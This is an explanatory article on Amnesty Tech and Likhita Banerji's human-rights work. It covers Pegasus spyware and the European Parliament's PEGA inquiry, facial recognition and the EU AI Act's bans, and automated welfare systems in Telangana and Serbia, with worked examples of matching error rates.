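# Likhita Banerji and Amnesty Tech on AI, human rights and the EU AI Act

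## From spyware research to the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, 2022 to 2024

Likhita Banerji is a human-rights researcher who heads the Algorithmic Accountability Lab at Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's programme on technology and human rights. The Lab investigates how governments use automated systems, for instance to decide who receives welfare benefits. Before leading it, Banerji worked at Amnesty on surveillance, particularly the spyware that governments buy from private companies. Amnesty later applied much the same legal reasoning to the EU's AI Act and welfare algorithms, and the reasoning is easiest to understand in the case of spyware.

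Amnesty Tech has only 30 people, according to a biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary* written by Damini Satija, and they work on spyware and cyberattacks, state use of AI, the big technology companies and children's rights online. Its Security Lab examines phones and computers for traces of attack. Its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, as Amnesty International describes it, brings together data scientists, human-rights researchers and specialists in economic and social rights. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a guide for people who want to investigate public-sector algorithms themselves, identifies two of the difficulties of this work: governments deploy the systems opaquely, and the people affected are hard to reach.

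Damini Satija, a former policy adviser at a British government advisory body on data and AI, joined Amnesty to set up the Lab and was its first leader. The Lab was then a team of seven, according to Amnesty International's staff biography *Damini Satija*. She later became interim director of Amnesty Tech. Banerji's title in October 2023 was still "Researcher and Advisor on technology and human rights". By the 2024 edition of re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin, she was head of the Lab. According to re:publica's speaker page *Likhita Banerji*, she focuses on technologies of censorship, control and surveillance that threaten social movements and fuel discrimination.

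### The tests a state has to pass

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, as does, in Europe, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Police may still tap a suspect's phone, but the state must justify the intrusion, and lawyers usually divide that justification into tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. Legality means that a public law authorises the intrusion and is clear enough for people to foresee when the state may use the power. Necessity means that the intrusion serves a legitimate aim, such as solving a serious crime, and that no less intrusive method would work. Proportionality means that the harm to rights must not outweigh the benefit, so even a useful measure can fail. The state must meet all three tests, so surveillance that no law authorises is unlawful even if it solves crimes.

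Human-rights treaties bind states but, for the most part, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill some of this gap. They give every company a responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the government it deals with does so. To meet it, a company must carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm that its products and customers may cause, acting to prevent it, and accounting for what it did. The Principles are not binding law, so campaigners press legislatures to turn them into legal duties. Someone whose rights a state has violated is entitled to an investigation and redress, but secret surveillance makes these unusually hard to obtain because most victims never learn that their rights were violated.

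Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can fail on all these counts while working as designed. A government customer chooses a phone and the software infects it, sometimes through a "zero-click" exploit that needs no action from the owner. The operator can then read messages, including those sent through encrypted apps, and follow the owner's movements. In 2018 a Pegasus customer infected the phone of Siddharth Varadarajan, founding editor of the Indian news site The Wire. Amnesty International's *India* (2023) revisits the case.

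On legality, NSO says it sells only to government agencies, but by December 2023 the Indian authorities had not said whether they had ever bought or used Pegasus, so nobody outside could point to the law or order behind the hack. On necessity, Amnesty's position is that spying on journalists solely for doing their work has no legitimate aim. The hack also fails the proportionality test, since an editor's phone holds the messages of colleagues and sources whom no one suspects of anything. On remedy, India's Supreme Court set up a technical committee in 2021 to investigate Pegasus, and Amnesty answered its questions in a letter that The Wire published. The committee finished in 2022. The court noted that the authorities "did not cooperate", and it has not released the findings.

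The example is incomplete, because no one has publicly identified the customer and a secret authorisation may exist. But a more accurate or reliable Pegasus would have repaired none of these failures, which is the reason to judge the use rather than the product. It also explains why Amnesty demands a ban on highly invasive spyware that "cannot be independently audited or limited in its functionality". If nobody can audit the tool, no judge can check that its operator obeyed the warrant, and without limits on the tool, the operator gets the whole phone whatever the warrant allows. The demand is therefore narrower than it first looks. Spyware with tamper-proof logs and a hard cap on what it collects would fall outside the definition, though its use would still have to pass the tests.

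### The Pegasus committee, 19 April 2022

Pegasus became a European scandal in July 2021, when the Pegasus Project, a collaboration of more than 80 journalists coordinated by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories, published its work on a leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty's Security Lab did the forensic analysis. In March 2022 the European Parliament created a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, into Pegasus and similar spyware. It first met on 19 April 2022, and a notice from IEU Monitoring (2022) lists Banerji and Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of the Security Lab, among the six invited experts.

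Parliament released a video but no transcript. The German site Netzpolitik published an unofficial transcript with its article *Der Staatstrojaner-Ausschuss nimmt seine Arbeit auf* (2022) ("The state-trojan committee starts work"). Software generated the transcript, which has many errors (Banerji becomes "Nikita Banerjee" in the chair's introduction), so it is more reliable for the sense of what people said than for their exact words.

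Of Amnesty's two speakers, Ó Cearbhaill presented the evidence. The Security Lab had first found Pegasus in 2018, targeting an Amnesty colleague who worked on Saudi Arabia. The lab had since examined hundreds of phones and learned to recognise the traces the spyware leaves. Ó Cearbhaill described cases in the EU: investigative journalists in Hungary, opposition figures in Poland around the 2019 elections, two journalists at the French outlet Mediapart, and Carine Kanimba in Belgium, who was then campaigning for her father's release from detention in Rwanda.

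Members of Parliament, who spoke both before and after the experts' opening statements, disagreed about what the problem was. Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch liberal who became the committee's rapporteur, asked how much NSO knows about its customers' targets, because sanctions might depend on the answer. Dragoș Tudorache asked who controls the software after a sale and who holds the stolen data. Saskia Bricmont of the Greens and Cornelia Ernst of the Left had called for a ban before the experts spoke. On the right, Juan Ignacio Zoido of Spain had asked at the outset for evidence of Pegasus being used against terrorists and organised crime, and said that security services must have the tools they need, with guarantees. Beata Kempa of Poland argued that a state's technology must be at least as good as that of the criminals it pursues, provided independent courts approve its use, and objected to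 an inquiry that singled out Poland and Hungary.

Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, addressed in 't Veld's question. He said that some central entity, probably NSO, sets up the servers through which data from hacked phones flow. He could not say for certain whether the company also looks at the data.

Banerji spoke last and began with the uncertainty over whether NSO could see what its customers did. NSO had said it could not, but recent reports suggested it could. She argued that this confusion results from missing regulation and is a reason why such a company cannot regulate itself. Her argument is stronger for not depending on which account is true. If NSO can see the targets, it has known about the abuse, and if it cannot, it cannot do the due diligence expected under the Guiding Principles.

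Bricmont had already thanked the guests for their investigations, without which, she said, the scandals would have stayed hidden. Banerji argued that disclosures by civil society "cannot represent the only form of check" on the industry and its clients, and that governments had done far too little. She also argued that the problem extended beyond one company, because Amnesty had documented other malware campaigns in India and Vietnam.

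She also described harms beyond the hacking of phones. Suspicion alone makes activists censor themselves, even when nobody can prove surveillance. Women who defend human rights face a graver threat because attackers can leak what they find or use it in smear campaigns. Exile does not end the threat, because governments follow people across borders. If she is right, a count of confirmed infections understates the damage, and a proportionality test that weighs only the intrusion on the target misses much of the harm.

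On Amnesty's behalf, she called for a moratorium, starting at once, under which nobody would sell, export, transfer or use surveillance technology until there were proper safeguards for human rights. She also asked for independent oversight, stronger domestic laws, export controls and human-rights due diligence by companies. She urged the committee to put the experience of people under surveillance at the centre of its work.

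No member replied. The chair, Jeroen Lenaers, closed the session as soon as she had finished speaking, so the nearest thing to a response is what members had said earlier. Zoido's question never got a proper answer. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab came closest when he rejected the contrast between public protection and regrettable abuses as a false dichotomy, but no one on the panel could say how often Pegasus had helped to stop a serious crime. Any argument about necessity is incomplete without that information, which governments and NSO are in a position to provide.

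### Apple's warnings and NSO's reply

On 31 October 2023, Apple warned iPhone users in several countries that "state-sponsored attackers" might have targeted them. More than 20 journalists and opposition politicians in India reportedly received the warning. Banerji responded the same day in Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2023). She said the notifications confirmed that states' abuse of spyware "continues unabated", and that the Indian reports were particularly worrying with state and national elections months away. She called for prompt and impartial investigations and repeated Amnesty's demand that governments ban spyware that no one can audit or limit.

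A ban went further than the moratorium of 2022. Amnesty Tech was already asking for one in May 2023, when Amnesty International's *Armenia/Azerbaijan* (2023) presented evidence of Pegasus attacks on at least 12 Armenian public figures during the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh.

"Confirmed" overstated what was known that October day. Apple cautions that some of its warnings may be false alarms, Newslaundry (2023) reported, and the company told Indian media that it did not attribute the warnings to any specific state-sponsored attacker. Anonymous government sources blamed an "algorithm malfunction", according to an India Today story that The Record cited.

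Forensic work then partly confirmed what Banerji had said. In December the Security Lab and The Washington Post reported traces of Pegasus activity on the phones of two Indian journalists who had received Apple's warning. One was Varadarajan, whom someone had tried to hack again on 16 October. The other was Anand Mangnale of the Organised Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, who was working on a story about alleged stock manipulation when a zero-click exploit arrived over iMessage on 23 August. His phone was running the newest version of Apple's software. Amnesty found the same attacker-controlled email address on both phones and concluded that a single Pegasus customer was behind both attempts. There is no sign that the attack on Varadarajan succeeded, and it is unclear whether the one on Mangnale did. The finding also doesn't establish what happened to the other people Apple warned.

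NSO told the Post that it could not discuss specific customers, but that all of them are "vetted law enforcement and intelligence agencies" that license its products only to fight terrorism and major crime. It added that its policies and contracts provide ways to avoid targeting journalists, lawyers, human rights defenders and dissidents who are not involved in serious crime, and that it has "no visibility to the targets".

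The last claim weakens the ones before it. Vetting comes before the sale, and a company that cannot see the targets will mostly learn from outsiders that a customer has broken its contract. It can act then, and Sandrine Rigaud of Forbidden Stories had told the PEGA committee that NSO claimed to have cut off seven unnamed countries. But waiting for journalists to discover abuse is not due diligence under the Guiding Principles. NSO has a decent defence for not seeing the targets, since nobody should want a private foreign firm reading police investigation files. However, that defence supports using an independent auditor with security clearance rather than leaving things as they are.

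### What became of the recommendations

The European Parliament took much the same view of auditors. On 15 June 2023 it voted by 411 to 97, with 37 abstentions, for its *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* (2023), which came out of PEGA's inquiry. The text applies the tests to spyware almost one by one. Use must be proportionate and never arbitrary, and states may authorise it only in narrow circumstances defined beforehand. An independent body should be able to audit every purchase. Parliament told Poland and Hungary to require independent judicial authorisation and give citizens meaningful legal remedies, and it asked the Commission to propose legislation promptly.

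Parliament's recommendations include much of Banerji's list from April 2022, but not the moratorium. Rebecca White, a campaigner at Amnesty Tech, called that omission "particularly disappointing" in Amnesty International's *EU*, noted that the recommendations are not binding, and said that even full implementation would not protect people from tools like Pegasus. Amnesty thought no rules would be enough for this class of tool, whereas the majority in Parliament thought a state could use spyware lawfully under strict enough rules.

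The Commission gave little to either side. In November 2023, more than five months after the vote, it had still not formally responded to the European Parliament, and members passed a second text, the *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023), by 425 votes to 108.

On 3 July 2026, Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* reported that a Pegasus customer had hacked the iPhone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and substitute member of the PEGA committee, around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023. On the first date, the committee's draft report was circulating by text message and email, and Kouloglou was in hospital for surgery. Thanasis Koukakis, a reporter and spyware victim who had testified to PEGA a month earlier, visited him that day. The hackers may have picked up medical conversations as well as parliamentary ones.

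Citizen Lab did not name a government and found no indication that Greece was responsible. It linked the first infection to an operator that had earlier targeted exiled Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists in Europe. Apple had sent Kouloglou three warnings, but he did not recall receiving any of them. Members had asked for a phone-checking service at PEGA's first meeting, and Parliament offers one, but Citizen Lab suspects too few people use it.

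Elina Castillo Jiménez of the Security Lab responded for Amnesty this time, calling in Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) for an independent investigation and a roadmap for carrying out PEGA's recommendations. In EDRi's *Joint Statement* (2026), a coalition of civil society groups added that states should notify people they have put under surveillance, because the right to a remedy means little without notification. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reported in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* that the Commission had still proposed no law on spyware abuse by 19 October. A spokesperson described the Commission's efforts to protect its own staff from cyberattacks but did not comment on legislation.

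## Facial recognition and the bans in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Cameras with facial recognition can check everyone who walks past them. Amnesty began campaigning against this practice in 2021, first in New York and Hyderabad and then in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Banerji seems to have made no public statement on the Act while the EU was negotiating it. Mher Hakobyan spoke for Amnesty on the law, and Matt Mahmoudi on facial recognition. Many of the demands came from a coalition led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups.

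### How face matching works

A phone that unlocks by facial recognition compares one face with one stored face. Police systems usually do one-to-many matching, which compares a face with every face on a watchlist. The software first finds a face in the image. A neural network then turns it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person. The software compares this template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system raises an alert. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer of the people the police are looking for.

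*Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026) reports that Delhi Police treats a similarity of 80% as a positive identification. The chance that such a match is right is not necessarily 80%, because it also depends on how many people walk past the camera and how many are on the watchlist.

Take a hypothetical railway station, with numbers that describe no real system. In one day 100,000 people pass its cameras. The watchlist has 1,000 people on it, and 20 of them come through the station. When the software compares two different people, it wrongly declares a match once in a million comparisons. But it compares every passer-by with all 1,000 entries, so (if the errors are independent) the chance that someone who isn't on the list sets off an alert is

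1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Across the day that makes roughly 100 false alerts. If the system also catches 90% of the 20 people it is looking for, it raises 18 correct ones. About 85% of the alerts therefore point to the wrong person, even though the software was wrong about only 0.1% of the crowd.

The length of the list matters as much as the size of the crowd. With a million people on the list and the same error rate per comparison, the formula gives a false alert for 63% of passers-by. An operator would have to raise the threshold a long way and accept more misses. Lists of that size may already exist. Herta Security, a Spanish company, makes software used on railways in eastern India. One of its business partners told Schmidt and colleagues that the watchlist there has around a million people on it, and that a single camera at the busiest station captures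 10,000 people in five minutes.

A false alert does little harm if an officer checks it properly, but some officers don't. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a British man named Choudhury who spent ten hours in a cell before anyone showed him the suspect's picture. The officers then laughed at how little the two men looked alike. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that bias in the software may have led to the arrest. In Delhi, The Wire and the Pulitzer Center found people whom police had arrested on the basis of facial recognition alone. Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* describes one man, "Ali", who then spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial. These cases don't establish how often checks fail, but they are a reason not to treat human verification as a sufficient safeguard.

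### The objection to software that works

Better software would reduce these errors, but Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* argues that facial recognition threatens rights "when it works, and also when it doesn't work". To find 20 people at the hypothetical station, the software would have to make a template of all 100,000 faces, even if it were perfectly accurate. Almost none of these people are suspected of anything, which is why Amnesty thinks the practice cannot pass the proportionality test. Amnesty adds that correct identification makes discriminatory policing more effective, and that people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest. In Amnesty's response to the European Parliament's vote on the Act, Hakobyan said, "No fixes, technical or otherwise, can make it compatible with human rights law."

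The strength of this argument depends on how intrusive the scan itself is. Someone could reply that a template the software discards after half a second is a trivial intrusion, much less than an officer asking for a name. That reply is weaker because people in the crowd have no way of knowing that the software discards it. The argument also fits live scanning better than some retrospective searches. A detective who compares one picture from a murder scene with police photographs of convicted people scans no crowd. But the same software can identify everyone in footage of a demonstration, and Amnesty and the coalition wanted to ban both uses.

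### What Amnesty found in New York and Hyderabad

Amnesty's Ban the Scan campaign began in New York, where volunteers marked the cameras visible in street-level images of the city's intersections. Amnesty counted at least 15,000 that could be used for facial recognition. In 2022 the campaign reported that residents of areas with more stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street, were also more exposed to facial recognition. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, non-white residents faced a higher concentration of police cameras. But the camera locations show only where the police could use facial recognition, and busy districts may have more cameras and patrols simply because they are busy.

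The police department's records are better evidence. In September 2020, Amnesty asked the department for files on the surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests, and the department refused. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, sued on Amnesty's behalf, and in 2022 a court ordered disclosure. In November 2025, the two groups published their findings, drawn from more than 2,700 documents, in Amnesty International's *USA* (2025).

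Most of the examples don't involve mistaken identity. On New Year's Eve 2019, police ran a search on two men in Times Square after someone reported that they had no women with them and weren't dancing, and that one had shouted into a phone in "a Middle Eastern language". In April 2020 the police identified two singers because of the content of their music video. In June they looked for a protester who had written online that "cops should die", which Amnesty calls hyperbole, though a police force could reasonably want to check such a post. The software may have found the right person every time, but the department could not know, because it had stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rate too high.

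Campaigners picked these examples, so we can't use them to estimate what share of searches concerned real crimes, but they show that internal rules were a weak safeguard. According to Amnesty International, officers violated their department's own policy by working with the US Marshals Service to have a facial recognition company monitor a private Instagram account.

In Hyderabad, Amnesty worked with the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, and the free-expression organisation Article 19. Local volunteers mapped visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh. Police documents specified cameras of at least two megapixels, from which the researchers calculated a field of vision of at least 30 metres. They estimated that the cameras covered 530,864 square metres of the surveyed area in Kala Pathar (53.7%) and 513,683 in Kishan Bagh (published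 as 62.7%). The Kishan Bagh percentage looks like a slip for 67.2%, since Amnesty gives the surveyed area there as about 764,208 square metres.

These figures measure coverage by cameras rather than by facial recognition. They also come from two neighbourhoods in a very large city, so they don't quite support Mahmoudi's remark, in Amnesty International's announcement, that it was "almost impossible to walk down the street without risking exposure to facial recognition". Mahmoudi was partly looking ahead to a command centre that Hyderabad was building, which could reportedly process video from up to 600,000 cameras at once. India had no law governing how the police used it. Amnesty's volunteers had also found dozens of videos of officers photographing people in the street with tablets, sometimes after telling them to take off their masks.

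The activist S. Q. Masood, whom police had photographed in this way, sued over Telangana state's use of facial recognition. The Express Tribune's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022) called it the first such case in India. The government said it needed the technology to prevent crime and find missing children.

### The Delhi protests of July 2026

The same argument reached India's Supreme Court after student protests over leaked exam papers. In July 2026 the protesters, led by a group called the Cockroach Janta Party, gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, where police put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. Police sources quoted in The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) said the target was people with criminal backgrounds who might "infiltrate the protest", not ordinary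 protesters. India's solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, told the Delhi High Court that the measures were "absolutely necessary" and that it was "ironical" to claim privacy at a public gathering, according to Nukta's *Modi faces challenge from activists over AI-powered surveillance at India youth protest* (2026).

In August the police told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records in a week. In *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, Roy quotes their affidavit as denying that the system creates or keeps profiles of "every individual present at the protest site". The system may not store everyone's profile, but it has to scan a person's face to tell whether they have a record. A Reuters reporter walking past a police van saw his own face on a monitor inside, in a green box with a match score.

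Then a newspaper checked 205 of the matches, all of them people accused of murder, rape or similar crimes, against police, jail and court records. At least 25 of them, or 12%, had been in prison when the system placed them at the protest, according to a summary in Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*. The true number of false matches among the 205 could be higher, because the check could not detect a false match with someone who was at home that day. The 12% can't be applied to the other 2,668 people, who were not selected in the same way. The police say they don't act on a match until officers have verified it in the field. By their own account, much of that verification was still pending, and the Supreme Court had already allowed the government to proceed against the people on the list.

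Activists and an opposition politician, rather than Amnesty, brought the legal challenges. In Amnesty International's *Crackdown on peaceful protesters in New Delhi raises serious human rights concerns* (2026), Amnesty's Indian chair, Aakar Patel, criticised the use of force and the suspension of mobile internet. But the petition by A. A. Rahim, a member of India's upper house, uses reasoning much like Amnesty's. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), Rahim argues in the petition that no law authorises biometric surveillance of a peaceful assembly, so the practice fails the test of legality before proportionality is considered.

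### From the Commission's proposal to Article 5

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and agreed a compromise with the member states that December. The EU adopted the final law in 2024, and the bans, which are in Article 5, took effect in February 2025. Amnesty's demands fared as follows.

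| | Amnesty's demand | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, three exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | High-risk | Ban, except for police investigating a serious crime with a court's permission | High-risk, with extra rules for police |
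| Predictive policing | Ban | High-risk | Ban on predictions from profiling, location or past offences | Ban only if the prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Social scoring | Ban | Ban for public authorities | Ban for public and private bodies | Ban for public and private bodies if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
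| Migration | Ban on discriminatory profiling and on forecasts used to stop people crossing borders | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk, with borders outside the ban on live identification |
| Exports | Ban | No ban | Ban on exporting prohibited systems | No ban |

Rasha Abdul Rahim, then director of Amnesty Tech, gave the first response in 2021. She welcomed the ban on social scoring, but said that police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage and that the exceptions for live use would cover people suspected of entering a country irregularly. Her second concern had some basis, because the Commission took its list of crimes from the European arrest warrant, which includes helping people to enter or stay without permission. The final list omits that offence, which is a little-noticed improvement for migrants.

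The campaign came closest to its goal when Parliament backed a ban on mass surveillance. Hakobyan called the ban a "landmark decision", though Parliament had refused to outlaw systems that profile migrants and forecast their movements. Before the final talks in autumn 2023, Amnesty International and more than 155 other organisations asked for a ban on live and retrospective facial recognition in all public spaces, including border areas and around detention centres. The December deal did not include this ban. Hakobyan accused Parliament of giving in to pressure from member states and said in Amnesty International's response that the EU had set "a devastating precedent globally".

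Some of the final bans are narrower than they sound. Because the rule on predictive policing includes the word "solely", it does not ban systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban on emotion recognition covers employers and schools but not police or border guards, who have far more power over the people they assess. Article 2 also exempts any system that a state uses exclusively for national security. Amnesty considers this a serious gap because governments often cite national security to justify surveillance of activists and journalists.

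### The exceptions for live identification

Under Article 5, police may use live identification in public to search for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in one of 16 categories of crime, from murder and rape to drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police may use live identification for these purposes only in member states that have passed a law permitting it.

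Supporters of the deal said that it allowed only limited use, with safeguards. The hypothetical station gives this argument some support. If the list contains one kidnapped child instead of 1,000 people, the same software produces about one false alert every ten days. Such a search would last hours, and a life might depend on it. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act lets police use the system only to "confirm" the identity of a person they are already looking for, which should rule out searches with no particular person in mind. Scanning a demonstration as Delhi Police did would be illegal.

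Governments were not united, however. Austria said in a formal statement that the exceptions were "too far-reaching" for its understanding of proportionality.

Hakobyan answered that Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories shows that "no safeguards can prevent" the harm. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Hyderabad had no law on facial recognition, so it can't show that a strict law fails, and New York had an internal policy rather than a requirement for a judge's approval. A better argument for Amnesty is that police need cameras, software and databases in place before they can use any exception, and a later government can then add to the list of permitted purposes. According to Civilsdaily, Delhi Police first acquired facial recognition to trace missing children. Article 5 also permits searches for missing people.

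EDRi also complained that no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public before, and that the Act now gave them a template for doing so. But the Act also bans the practice by default, and any country may make the ban complete. Whether the Act improved on the old position therefore depends on how many national parliaments pass laws to use the exceptions. Spain had not passed one by July 2026.

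The Act is less strict about recorded footage. Police need authorisation and the search must be targeted, but it doesn't have to fall under one of the three exceptions.

### Exports

Amnesty also wanted to stop European companies from exporting technology they could not sell for use in the EU. In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Hakobyan cited the use of French, Swedish and Dutch surveillance technology in China's programmes against the Uyghurs, and of a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem. Parliament had included an export ban in its text, but the negotiators dropped it.

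Herta Security's business in India is an example of what that omission permits. A source at one of its Indian partners estimated that Herta's software runs on more than 4,000 cameras in the country. Four legal scholars told Schmidt and colleagues that two of the deployments, on the eastern railways and across the city of Ahmedabad, would be unlawful inside the EU. The EU has given Herta more than €3.3 million in research funding since 2020. Herta said that it takes such concerns seriously but cannot control how public authorities use its products. Innefu Labs, an Indian company that has supplied Delhi Police, similarly told Amnesty in 2021 that the police had no obligation to follow its terms. NSO also defended Pegasus on the grounds that it did not see what its customers did.

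Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, still wants an export ban. It would be hard to write because Article 5 mostly bans uses, and the same program that scans a million commuters in Kolkata could also search for one kidnapped child in Barcelona. A workable rule would probably have to license each sale based on the buyer and the purpose, and require someone to check later that the buyer had stuck to that purpose.

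## Automated welfare systems and the argument about austerity, 2023 to 2025

S. Q. Masood, the activist who sued Telangana over facial recognition, also took the state to court over food rations. Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards that entitled poor families to subsidised grain. From 2016 its officials checked claims with Samagra Vedika, software that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Its developer first built it for the Hyderabad police.

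Welfare systems like this one became the main subject of the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which repeatedly examined two techniques. Entity resolution determines whether records in different databases refer to the same person. Risk scoring ranks people by their predicted chance of fraud or error, so officials can choose whom to investigate.

### How two people become one

Telangana's databases hold names, addresses and dates of birth, but clerks spell and record them in different ways, so a search for identical entries would miss many true matches. In a 2024 technical explainer, Amnesty International described how entity resolution software handles these differences. The software first cleans the records and groups those that look roughly alike, because comparing every pair among more than 380 million records would take far too long. It then scores each pair within a group for similarity,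 as in face matching, and counts those above a threshold as matches. Finally, it brings together all the records that seem to belong to one person.

Two hypothetical men, Ramesh and Ramesh Kumar, come from the same part of Warangal. Ramesh has a food card and no car, while Ramesh Kumar owns a car. Neither has a birth certificate, so clerks have entered 1 January as the birthday for both.

| | Food card | Vehicle register | Similarity | Weight |
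|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | K. Ramesh | K. Ramesh Kumar | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Address | Old Bazaar, Warangal | Old Bazar Road, Warangal | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Date of birth | 1 January 1961 | 1 January 1961 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

Multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding the results gives 0.865. If the threshold is 0.85, the software merges the two men, and Ramesh's profile now includes a car. Telangana doesn't give food cards to families with a four-wheeler, so he loses his. A threshold of 0.90 would have saved it. But a real car owner whose two records score 0.88 would then keep a card he isn't entitled to. (Telangana has not published its formula, so the weights here are only illustrative.)

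Something similar happened to Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The software confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. Bee traced the car's real owner with the help of Masood's organisation. The officials admitted the mistake but still refused her the card, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much.

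In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards. By July, officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The state had said it linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 7.5% covers cards lost for any reason, including human error, and leaves out families who never applied for a recheck. The state could also cite the 92.5% of applications it did not approve, but Bee's experience is a reason not to assume that every refusal was correct.

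The journalists found all this before Amnesty published its work on Samagra Vedika. They filed more than 50 information requests across three states. Shrivastava (2024) recalls in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* that they still had to piece together the totals from jumbled figures presented in courts and the state assembly.

### The audit Amnesty could not finish

Amnesty spent 2023 trying to measure the errors itself. An auditor would ideally have a system's data, documentation and code, but the state had refused to give journalists the code, saying that the developer, Posidex, had rights over it. So the researchers planned to test EntityMatch, the commercial product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They would invent records, decide in advance which belonged to the same person, and submit many versions to the software. Counting the wrong matches would show how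 accurate and consistent the software was, and whether its mistakes affected some groups more than others.

The plan to test EntityMatch failed because access cost too much. Buyers of such software may also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would make it harder to publish the results. Posidex did not reply when Amnesty International wrote to it. Even a completed test would have left out Telangana's data and settings, and the choice of threshold can matter as much as the software. Amnesty therefore has no error rate of its own for Samagra Vedika.

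David Nolan, a researcher at the Lab, told Al Jazeera that the price of these systems creates a bad incentive. A state that has paid for one has to show savings, so it will try to catch more fraudulent claims and will probably reject more honest ones as a result. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Amnesty's explainer mainly cites a state presentation to the World Bank that put savings first and mentioned false accusations much later.

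In its December 2025 toolkit, Amnesty International shares what the Lab learned from cases like this. It advises investigators to start by asking whether a local group is already doing the work and whether the people affected want it done. They should file many freedom of information requests, read procurement documents, and ask claimants for their decision letters, which may reveal that software played a part. They should combine technical work with interviews, so that a refusal to hand over code doesn't end the project, and plan from the start how the findings could support a campaign or a court case. Amnesty warns that even a request for information can endanger people by alerting the authorities, and tells investigators to stop if they can't reduce the risk.

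This is sensible advice for finding harm. It is less useful for measuring harm, because interviews can show that a system has hurt people but not how often.

### Serbia's Social Card

Serbia's Social Card registry is simpler than Samagra Vedika. Since March 2022 it has collected data on income, property and employment from several state databases and compared them with the rules for social assistance. When the data conflict with the rules, a social worker receives a colour-coded notice, with red for the most urgent cases. The registry is legally the authoritative source, so anyone who disputes an entry must get it corrected in the original database.

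The A 11 Initiative, a Serbian human-rights group, challenged the Social Card Law before the Constitutional Court in April 2022 and also asked Amnesty for help. The court had still not responded when the group published *Two Years of the Social Card Law*. Researchers for Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) interviewed 21 people who had lost assistance, as well as social workers and officials, and studied five appeal files.

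Mirjana lost her assistance after a human-rights organisation gave her 20,000 dinars (about €170) towards her daughter's funeral. The registry counted the gift as income. She won her appeal, but it took months. Dinko's family of nine lost their assistance because of two cars that his father had sold for scrap years earlier. Social workers had known that such records were unreliable, because scrap dealers often don't re-register the cars they buy from Roma. But many social workers now told claimants that the new system had decided and there was nothing they could do.

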